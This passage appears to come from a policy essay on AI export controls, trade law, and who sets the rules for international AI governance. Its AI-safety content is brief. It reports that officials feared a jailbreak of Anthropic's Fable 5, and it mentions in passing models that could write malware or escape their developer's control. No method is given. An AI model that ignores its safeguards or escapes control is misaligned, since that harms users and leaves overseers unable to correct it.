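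Epoch AI's prices give some idea of what the controls cost civilians. It puts Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, but the B300 does roughly 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. On paper, a Chinese hospital training a program to read scans on Huawei's chip therefore pays more than three times as much for the same arithmetic. The cost may be about the same on either chip when the work depends on how fast memory supplies data, as it often does in running a chatbot. Nvidia's better software probably makes the real difference larger. This is a serious burden, but a much smaller one than having no AI at all.

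The balance also depends on how much foreigners count. Suppose a control slows medical AI in China and costs 2,000 lives there. It also lowers by one percentage point the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 Americans, which saves 1,000 American lives on average. The control does more harm than good if everyone counts equally, but it is worthwhile if an American life counts three times as much as a Chinese one. Citizenship might justify some extra weight when the United States is only keeping its own chips at home. It justifies much less when the US government stops a Malaysian company from renting out machines it already owns, because that hinders the company instead of just helping Americans.

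### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids most bans and licensing limits on exports. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also concern nuclear materials, or arms and other goods for supplying a military, or be taken during a war or another emergency in international relations. A separate WTO agreement has a very similar exception for services, which would matter for renting computing power.

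The United States argues that the words "which it considers" let each government judge for itself. WTO panels have rejected this reading since 2019, when one ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. It held that a government may largely decide what its essential security interests are and what protecting them requires, but must do so in good faith. Panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has at least a plausible connection to it. Russia passed this test because its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down.

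Other governments have failed to justify their actions on security grounds. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found that a global surplus of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

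China complained to the WTO about the chip controls that same month. The United States replied that trade adjudicators should not review national security matters. In mid-2025 the case was still in consultations, the talks that come before a panel. Winning might not have helped China much. The loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. The United States appealed the steel rulings to that body, which left them without legal effect.

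If a panel did rule on the chip controls, the part of Article XXI about supplying a military would cover sales to the Chinese armed forces even without an emergency. Sales to hospitals and shops would be harder to bring under it. The US government could argue that Chinese companies share technology with the army, but Ding's finding that China is well behind the United States in such sharing would weaken that argument. It could also cite tension over Taiwan as evidence of an emergency, but its offer to sell the H200 to China and its collection of a duty on those sales would make that somewhat harder to argue.

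Panels following the 2019 ruling look for a plausible connection between a measure and a security interest, which is a much lower standard than proportionality. A control could therefore be legal under Article XXI even if a milder one would work just as well. The American reading, that each government is its own judge, sets an even lower standard, and any other member can use it too. Under that reading, China can call almost any limit on its exports a security measure, and the United States has no legal ground for complaint.

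### The June order to Anthropic

Before June 2026, US export controls on AI had mostly covered hardware. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration would also have covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before it took effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law because it covered people who were only using a model.

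Anthropic responded by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. An engineer in Toronto who relied on Fable to repair her company's software lost access to the model overnight, and so did an engineer in Texas. In The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic calls the order a "misunderstanding" and warns that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

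The government never published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. According to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way to *jailbreak* Fable 5, or get it to ignore its safeguards. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and the models came back the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime.

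If officials did fear a jailbreak, their aim was legitimate. But an order restricting foreigners' access was a poor way to pursue it, because a jailbreak works for anyone who uses it. The order would not have stopped an American criminal from using Fable to attack a hospital, and it blocked harmless uses by foreigners, such as a Canadian nurse planning her shifts. Export law probably explains this mismatch, since it lets the department control what foreigners receive but not what Americans use at home.

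The government could have required Anthropic to fix the safeguards and to suspend the risky functions for all users until it did, which would have been milder and more effective. Something close to this happened, but only because Anthropic chose to cut off everybody. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, so the direct harm was probably modest, but the effect on trust may last longer. Foreign companies learned that the US government could take away a tool they used every day, without notice or public reasons. A hospital in Nairobi choosing between a closed American model and a Chinese one it can download will take that into account.

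### China's October draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the public had until 15 November to comment. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day it came out, before the list is final. It covers both licensing a technology to a foreign user and selling its Chinese owner to a foreign buyer.

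China's draft export control list ranges from plainly dangerous technologies to ordinary industrial ones. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious software, and would require licences for AI tools that help people find software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) also lists proposed bans on exporting large models trained on sensitive national data, and restrictions on certain techniques for designing AI chips.

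Foreigners who only want to use a Chinese model would lose much less under the draft than foreigners lost under the American order in June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft does not cover technology that is already public or access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to Chinese state television says AI companies can carry on selling as usual. But a foreign bank that wants to run a restricted model on its own machines would need the developer to get a licence.

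Banning exports of AI that writes malicious software is easy to defend. The ban is meant to protect people everywhere, it covers the dangerous ability itself, and almost nobody has an innocent need for that ability. Tools for finding software flaws are a harder case because defenders need them as much as attackers do, so requiring an export licence makes more sense than a ban.

Other parts of the draft look less like security measures. It covers advanced solar cells, a field in which Global Times says Chinese companies lead the world. Chinese experts in the same article defend the list partly as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The commerce ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. That benefits China's own side, even though the ministry says the draft doesn't target any country.

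谢 and 黄 report that AI technology which a developer exports by releasing it as open source would qualify for nearly automatic approval. This is odd if the main worry is misuse, because anyone can use published weights, including criminals, whereas a contract with one foreign bank gives only that bank access. Unless officials examine dangerous models before publication, the rule is strictest where they can most easily identify the user. It makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese models popular abroad, which is a commercial aim.

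### Swapping the two governments

The name-swapping test is unusually easy to apply to export controls because each government has now done to the other something like what it complains about. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes how the controls reached items outside China and required case-by-case review of sales for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the controls a power grab over global supply chains.

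The foreign direct product rule gives the United States the same kind of power over chips. If China may not decide what a Dutch factory does with a trace of Chinese metal, then the United States needs more than a trace of American technology to justify deciding where a Dutch factory sells its machines. It could point to a specific danger, such as a cluster large enough to train a model for hacking. Americans who rely on that reason have to accept it from China too if an American cluster poses the same danger to Chinese hospitals.

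Chinese officials are also inconsistent. Cui, who teaches trade law in Beijing, complains in Global Times that "certain countries" interfere with scientific exchange and hold back Chinese research. Yet he defends China's list as normal, since the United States, the European Union, Japan and others also manage technology exports. If it is normal for China to restrict AI chip designs to protect its technology, it can't be wrong for the United States to do the same merely because China loses. A consistent Chinese objection would have to be about how far the American controls go.

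The American chip rules go much further than China's draft. The draft applies to a list of technologies regardless of which country buys them, while the American rules single out China and affect buyers who have no connection with its army. But China is not yet ahead in frontier AI and has less to withhold. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. Those officials might restrict much more if a Chinese developer took the lead.

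### Which controls hold up

The best argument for the chip controls is the amount of computing power that unrestricted sales could give China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's estimate, adding three million of them to Huawei's 2026 contribution would more than quadruple it. China could then build some of the world's largest data centres. A government that believes very large training runs will soon produce dangerous abilities therefore has good reason not to sell a rival the chips for them.

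The Council overstates its case when it says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, about a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output. But Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Controls can therefore probably keep China short of computing power for the rest of the decade, which answers the common complaint that they are pointless because China will soon make its own chips.

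The best objection to these controls is that the shortages they cause fall mainly on researchers, patients and small businesses, who threaten nobody, while the Chinese army still gets its chips. The controls can also make Chinese leaders more afraid of losing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, such fear can cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead.

This objection is decisive against a general policy of keeping China behind, but not against controls on the largest concentrations of compute. A data centre with 100,000 chips can train a frontier model, while ten thousand clinics with a few chips each can't do so together. Blocking sales to the data centre but allowing them to the clinics would provide most of the security benefit with much less harm to civilians. Inspectors would need to check that the chips stayed at the clinics, and a buyer who refused inspection would have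 no strong complaint about being denied chips. The US government could bring its present rules closer to this by licensing small civilian purchases and rentals, publishing the size of cluster it considers dangerous, and reviewing that figure as models change.

Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines are harder to narrow, because a factory that can make chips for clinics can also make them for an army. These controls may be justified for a few years while there is no agreement on inspecting large data centres. They would be much harder to defend if China offered such inspections and the United States kept the controls.

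Either government is justified in refusing to supply armed forces, secret police and their suppliers, and in refusing to export tools built for attack. An emergency order to withdraw a dangerous model can also be justified if it covers everyone who could misuse the model and the government explains it soon afterwards. An order that applies only to users of certain nationalities does not meet the first condition. Charging a fee for a sale that officials describe as a threat to national security is also unjustified, because the money goes to the US Treasury and does nothing to protect the people in danger.

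## How stronger states and companies shape the rules

Malaysia's parliament makes the laws for data centres in Johor, but the US government now helps decide which customers they may serve. The US has this power because the chips depend on American technology, not because a treaty grants it. Strong states and companies often make rules for other people without winning a vote, so anyone who accepts Pogge's case against national nepotism needs to know how they do it.

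### Controlling what others need

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to use its control of chips to set rules for the whole world. Its Framework for AI Diffusion divided countries into three tiers, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits in numbers of advanced chips.

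| Tier | Countries | What they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom | As many chips as they liked |
| Capped countries | About 120, including India, Malaysia and Singapore | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Barred countries | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others | None |

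Large and small countries had the same cap of 50,000 chips, which allowed Singapore one chip for about every 120 people and India one for about every 29,000. The cap was less than a twentieth of the computing power that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has now.

The US government had a security reason for capping chip sales to friendly countries. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, explains that companies build data centres where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that the United States could not rely on those places to share its priorities or keep China out. The framework also sensibly exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips from licences and caps, so most hospitals and universities could carry on as before.

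Besides security, the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and it praised one provision for "keeping frontier training at home". That provision let trusted companies from the United States and its close allies put up to 7 per cent of their computing capacity in other countries. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, those chips did not count towards the host country's cap. A Malaysian company that met the same security requirements could apply for its own allowance, but it could buy at most 320,000 chips over two years, while an American competitor's allowance grew with its computing capacity.

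The capped countries had no vote on the framework. It took effect at once, though companies had 120 days to comply. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, records 67 public comments. Industry and partner governments also protested, and in May 2025, just before the 120 days ran out, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, the government formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, in the same rule that now requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. In less than two years, and without its agreement, Malaysia went from a planned cap to no cap to a licence requirement.

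### Supplying technology on conditions

A government can also shape what others do by offering them something. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an American AI exports programme to sell foreign buyers a complete package. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this "American AI technology stack" as chips, data storage and models, and the programme as a way to turn an advantage in chips into wider power. A Federal Register notice (2025) invited comments on the plan until 28 November 2025.

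Sellers may normally choose their terms, and a country that dislikes an offer can refuse it, but accepting a complete package makes later refusals harder. Once a health ministry has put its records on one supplier's machines and trained its staff on that supplier's models, leaving is expensive, and the supplier's government can add conditions that the ministry would have rejected at the start. Foreign customers experienced something like this in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the order, saying it was meant to keep infrastructure safe.

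Helberg is also the architect of Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States launched in December 2025. CNA's *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can benefit the Philippines* (2026) describes it as a non-binding pact to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, and to counter Chinese dominance. A non-binding pact can still create background rules, because these include practices as well as laws. Members who hope for American investment have a reason to trade as the group prefers.

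The Philippines joined in April 2026 and is to host a manufacturing hub of about 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) presents the case that the hub would make supply chains safer and create jobs. It also quotes analysts who see the hub as a symbolic return by the United States to the site of its largest overseas bases. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's April editorial, *Pax Silica* (2026), complained that the American announcement gave few details, and it asked for a transparent review.

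People who live on the site may lose their homes to the hub without having had a say in it. The Star's *Philippine tribe in limbo over US-led tech hub* (2026) follows Petronila Munoz, a tribal leader who does not know what will happen to the grassland where her people have lived for generations. According to China Military's *The bill for Manila's Pax Silica 'development' is far from settled* (2026), about 1,000 indigenous Aeta people live in the project area, and the promised jobs have not appeared. China's armed forces run that website and have an interest in the pact failing, and five months is too soon to judge a factory. The complaint about the Aeta is still a good one, because they are outsiders to the contest between the United States and China, and neither a safer supply chain for American data centres nor a job for someone in Manila would compensate them for losing their homes.

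### Choosing the forum

Unsurprisingly, China and the United States each prefer the forum where they have more support. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and many developing countries are friendly to China. In Pax Silica, the United States chooses whom to invite.

China has been active at the UN. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan to help poorer countries build AI skills in 2024 and an action plan in 2025. They think these efforts may be more performance than substance, but that they still earn China goodwill. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China's October draft offers the organisation's members easier exports, which are also technology supplied on conditions.

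The UN has created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

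American officials object to this approach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. His objection is partly reasonable, because nearly 200 governments can take years to agree on a text, and many of them jail their critics. But a panel that only reviews evidence does not control AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. That would be true only if a bad American standard were safer than a good one from another country, such as Brazil.

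Chinese experts make the opposite complaint. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. This is a good principle, but China may not accept it when it loses a dispute. In 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling for the Philippines against its claims in the South China Sea. A Filipino diplomat might therefore ask whether China would still support UN rules on AI if one of them went against a Chinese company.

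### Writing standards and tests

A technical standard usually begins as voluntary advice on how to build or test something. It becomes hard to avoid when governments copy it into law or refuse to buy products that don't meet it. WTO rules encourage copying by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Wong and Fedasiuk expect whichever country sets AI standards to strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad, since those companies will already comply.

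A Chinese benchmark shows how a safety standard can include political criteria. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published an AI safety test. Its "content safety" category, Wong and Fedasiuk explain, covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. If a Kenyan ministry bought only models that did well on this test, it might reject a model for discussing Taiwan frankly, while believing that the model was dangerous.

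American requirements also draw on America's own standards. To get trusted status under the Diffusion Framework, a foreign data centre had to comply with FedRAMP High, a security standard the US government developed for its own sensitive cloud data. Strict security is a sensible condition for holding 300,000 chips. But a company in São Paulo could still fairly ask whether an equally strict Brazilian standard would do, because it would have to learn another government's paperwork, which its American competitors mostly know already.

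Those who run tests on AI systems may end up with more influence than those who wrote the tests. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that authority over AI is shifting to those who control certification and audit bodies. Outsiders find AI systems hard to inspect, and few governments have the staff to try. A government that can't test a model itself has to trust someone else's certificate, just as most countries once accepted American approval of an airliner. This works well when the certifier is careful, but very badly when it is too close to the manufacturer.

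Formal votes give smaller countries only limited protection. Each national member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one vote, but experts write the drafts, and companies employ many of those experts. A company that sends ten engineers to every meeting will influence the text more than a standards office that votes on it by email. Chilton and Davis concluded that poor countries in the WTO needed lawyers more than extra rights, and such countries probably need engineers to help draft AI standards.

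### Lobbying with the race

Developers can also shape rules by persuading their own government that the country's success depends on theirs. *When the chips are down*, published in April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to get the policies they want. One of those co-authors sets out much of the evidence in an article for Transformer.

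OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and connect it to every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. This makes novelists who want to be paid for their books seem to be arguing against national security. OpenAI was already using the argument in 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

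Other companies have cited the race as a reason to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so we can't tell how much the warning mattered. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

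Companies that agree America should win the AI race disagree about how. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Tighter controls would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors, and looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips. Both companies may be sincere, and one of them may be right, but a legislator can't tell which from their shared goal of beating China, so she has to ask what each policy would do.

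Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for think-tank work that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. The article criticises that network too, which makes it more believable. It shows who lobbied, for what and with how much money, but it can't show what officials would have done without the lobbying. Kratsios and other officials may have held these views before any company paid to promote them.

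The rhetoric can also weaken safety rules in other countries by helping companies there resist regulation, as it can in the US. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published its Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

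### How Southeast Asia responds

The November export rule surprised several of these governments. On 18 November, the day before it took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, which helps to explain why he did not challenge the rule. The same day, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026), he was asking Washington what the rule meant. He planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the US had officially told him what it required.

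According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a data centre to have a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with "significant" computing power, set at roughly the power of 760 H100s. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one. Anyone may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it began to apply.

Singapore has tried to protect its reputation. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports a government statement that the country is a trusted hub with a strong rule of law and does not condone companies using it to get around other countries' laws. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the US rule could end the region's data centre boom. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also worry about reputations, but see a chance for governments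 to tighten their own supervision. If smuggling is the problem, better supervision would be worthwhile even without Washington's request.

Joining the American side has not guaranteed better treatment. Singapore signed up to Pax Silica at its launch and still needs licences. The Philippines joined later and does not, probably because it has far fewer data centres that Chinese companies might use. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* attributes these mixed signals to American officials pursuing two aims, winning a war and winning markets. The first means keeping the best American technology away from any country that might leak it, while the second means treating the same country as a customer. Officials therefore court Singapore and restrict it at the same time.

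Most governments in the region would rather not choose between the United States and China. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) notes that many states have hedged between great powers for decades and expects them to continue. A country can buy American chips and run Chinese open-weight models on them, leaving each side worried about losing its business. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls countries in this position swing states. Hedging gets them better prices but rarely a say in the rules. To get that, they would probably have to act together, because no single government can offer as much as a group can. For example, they could offer Washington one inspection system for data centres across Southeast Asia in return for equal treatment with American companies.

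Their formal rights depend heavily on the forum:

| Where the rule is made | Who decides | What Malaysia has | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | The US government | Neither a vote nor a seat, though it may comment | In force |
| Pax Silica | Members agree without binding one another, and the United States leads | Neither, unless it joins | Growing, with a hub planned in the Philippines |
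| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members, with China as the main promoter | A seat if it joins | China's draft export list offers members easier trade |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | A vote on appointments, but no seat as a government | Appointed in February |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody, since it only discusses | A seat | First session held, second due in 2027 |
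| ISO standards | National standards bodies | A vote | Work on AI continuing |

Malaysia has the most rights in forums whose decisions have the least force. It has the same seat as the United States in the UN Dialogue, but the Dialogue can't stop anything. The US government, by contrast, can stop a shipment of chips to Johor at short notice. People outside governments, such as the Aeta, have no seat in any of these bodies.

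### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Strong states have persuaded weaker ones to accept openly unequal rules before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other country that joins from getting them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified because they had tested a weapon before 1 January 1967. This cut-off date formally passes the name-swapping test because it doesn't name any country, but no other country could ever meet it.

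The other countries received two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it as fully as possible. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the early drafts, and countries without nuclear weapons, notably Mexico, pressed for these promises. Those countries also secured an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

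Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons received part of what they were promised. Many got reactors, training and equipment for treating cancer. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries that supply nuclear technology formed a separate group, and most buyers have no say in its rules. In 2008 the group opened nuclear trade to India, which had never joined the treaty, giving it a benefit that others had received in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. On disarmament, the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers all still have weapons, and none has a date for giving them up. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the treaty in 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect its borders, but Russia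 has since invaded it twice.

Around 190 countries joined all the same, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. Most had no wish to build a bomb and wanted to be sure that their neighbours wouldn't either, which made the treaty worth having even if the five powers never disarmed. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had been rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, and they began inspecting each other's sites before either joined. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and some countries gave in to pressure.

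An AI treaty could offer a similar benefit. Malaysia might agree not to host very large training runs if Indonesia and Thailand agreed too and inspectors could check. Exchanging technology would be harder to arrange than it is for nuclear power, because a model that repairs a hospital's software may also be able to break into it, whereas a power station can't be used as a bomb. Countries without frontier developers should also learn from Article VI, which has no deadline, and seek specific promises. A promise to "share the benefits of AI" would be easy to sign but so vague that almost nothing would count as breaking it. They could instead ask the United States to promise that hospitals everywhere will get repairs for known software flaws on the same day as American hospitals, since others could check whether it had done so.

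### Do only the strong enforce rules?

Defenders of rules made by great powers have a good reply to complaints about who gets a vote, which is that a fair rule protects nobody unless someone enforces it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it and it has not removed a single warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is less fair but has probably done more good, because powerful countries wanted it to work. On this view, a UN resolution on dangerous training runs would have no practical effect, while a US licence requirement blocks chip exports.

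The reply shows that a rule needs the support of the strong, but that doesn't mean the strong have to write it alone. The United States backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Richer countries later paid into a fund to help them, and both groups have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and countries have stopped making nearly all of the chemicals it covers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* warns that AI is a harder case because it is opaque, spreads quickly and belongs largely to private companies. These are reasons to expect weaker enforcement, but they apply equally to a rule that one government writes by itself.

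The Diffusion Framework can be judged by the fairness conditions that apply to any competition. It protected outsiders reasonably well, since keeping very large clusters from hostile actors would make people in many countries safer, and the exemption for small orders limited what capped countries could lose. It did badly on openness to new competitors, because a rule that keeps frontier training at home is meant to prevent a frontier developer from emerging in a place like Bangalore. The people it affected had almost no say before it took effect. It also placed no limit on the United States, although a model trained in Tennessee can escape its developer's control as easily as one trained in Johor. Enforcement by a strong state does not excuse these three failures, because the United States could have enforced a fairer version through the same customs system.

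A powerful country may take part only if the rules give it some advantage. Weaker countries can reasonably accept that advantage when the alternative is no rule and a serious danger, as most of them did in 1968. They have less reason to accept it when the danger is mild, or when the powerful country would want the rule anyway for its own protection.

### Telling safety from advantage

Governments nearly always describe their rules as safety measures, so a rule's design is more informative than its stated purpose. A safety rule normally specifies a danger and limits its cause, such as a certain amount of computing power or the ability to write malicious software. The 1,700-chip exemption and the H100-equivalent threshold in the November rule are both of this type. A rule that depends on where a company has its headquarters needs a further explanation.

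Conditions that have nothing to do with the danger are also grounds for suspicion. Under the Diffusion Framework, a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States. The first two affect whether chips reach China, but clean energy policy does not. Requirements to buy a whole package from one country's suppliers deserve the same suspicion, unless mixing suppliers would make the system less secure.

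A rule-maker that cares about safety should accept the limits it puts on others when it creates the same danger itself. It should also say what would make the rule unnecessary. A cap that stays in place however well inspectors can track chips is probably meant to keep someone behind rather than to solve a safety problem. Who lobbied for a rule is weaker evidence of its purpose, because a company can profit from a good safety rule, as makers of smoke alarms do. Such lobbying is still a reason to read the text more closely.

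Many rules will show signs of serving both safety and the stronger side's advantage. The affected country can then ask for changes that remove the advantage but keep the safety. A Kenyan ministry could offer to use the Chinese benchmark without its questions on territorial sovereignty. It could offer to buy secure American chips if it remained free to run Chinese or French models on them. These changes need not make anyone less safe, so if Beijing or Washington refused, the ministry would have fairly good reason to think the rule was meant to secure an advantage.

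## Restraint when a rival may not follow

No international rule limits how fast developers may make their models more capable, so a developer or government that thinks the pace is dangerous has to decide whether to slow down alone. Most say they can't, because a rival would carry on.

### The sucker exemption

Footballers sometimes regret the amount of deliberate fouling in their sport, but say they can hardly stop while their opponents do it. Pogge calls this plea the *sucker exemption*. On this view, nobody has to obey a rule if others break it and obeying would only let them take advantage.

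A country can reasonably drop some restraints when its rival does, but not all of them. Suppose two countries agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and one secretly breaks the agreement. The other may then train a larger model too, though it should return to the agreement if its rival does. But it must keep its safeguards against terrorists, because those protect people such as hospital patients and airline passengers, who haven't broken any agreement.

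Blocking a better rule is harder to excuse than refusing to hold back alone, because rivals can't take advantage of those who comply with a rule that binds everyone and that everyone can check. When the United States and its allies got rid of the fee for mining the seabed in 1994, they couldn't claim that it would have put their companies at a disadvantage, since other members' companies would have paid it too. Pogge argues that they couldn't excuse themselves by saying corrupt officials in poor countries would take the money either, because President Clinton could have pressed for terms that made sure it went to fighting poverty.

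When a government says that it can't slow down alone, we should look at what it does about slowing down together. It can make a conditional offer, such as "we will stop at this level if you do, and inspectors may check", which gives up very little until the other side accepts. It may reject an unenforceable draft agreement, but it should then suggest an enforceable one. Anthropic claims a similar exemption in its scaling policy, under which its duty to delay lapses when a careless competitor is close behind. The claim is easier to accept because Amodei also asks for laws that would bind both his company and its competitors.

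### Two games, and what inspectors do in each

Whether a conditional offer can work depends on whether the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, also called an *assurance game*. Only in a stag hunt would a side that was sure of the other's restraint slow down too. These tables use the same invented payoffs as the earlier discussion of racing, with the American payoff first and the Chinese one second.

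| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows down | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The US carries on | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | China slows down | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The US slows down | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| The US carries on | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, even if American officials know for certain that China has slowed down, the United States gets 4 by carrying on and only 3 by slowing down too. Inspectors help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If the United States cheats and nobody notices, it gets 4. If China notices at once and speeds up again, both get 2. With an even chance of detection, cheating yields 3 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. So keeping the agreement is the better choice only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheating and China acts on what they find.

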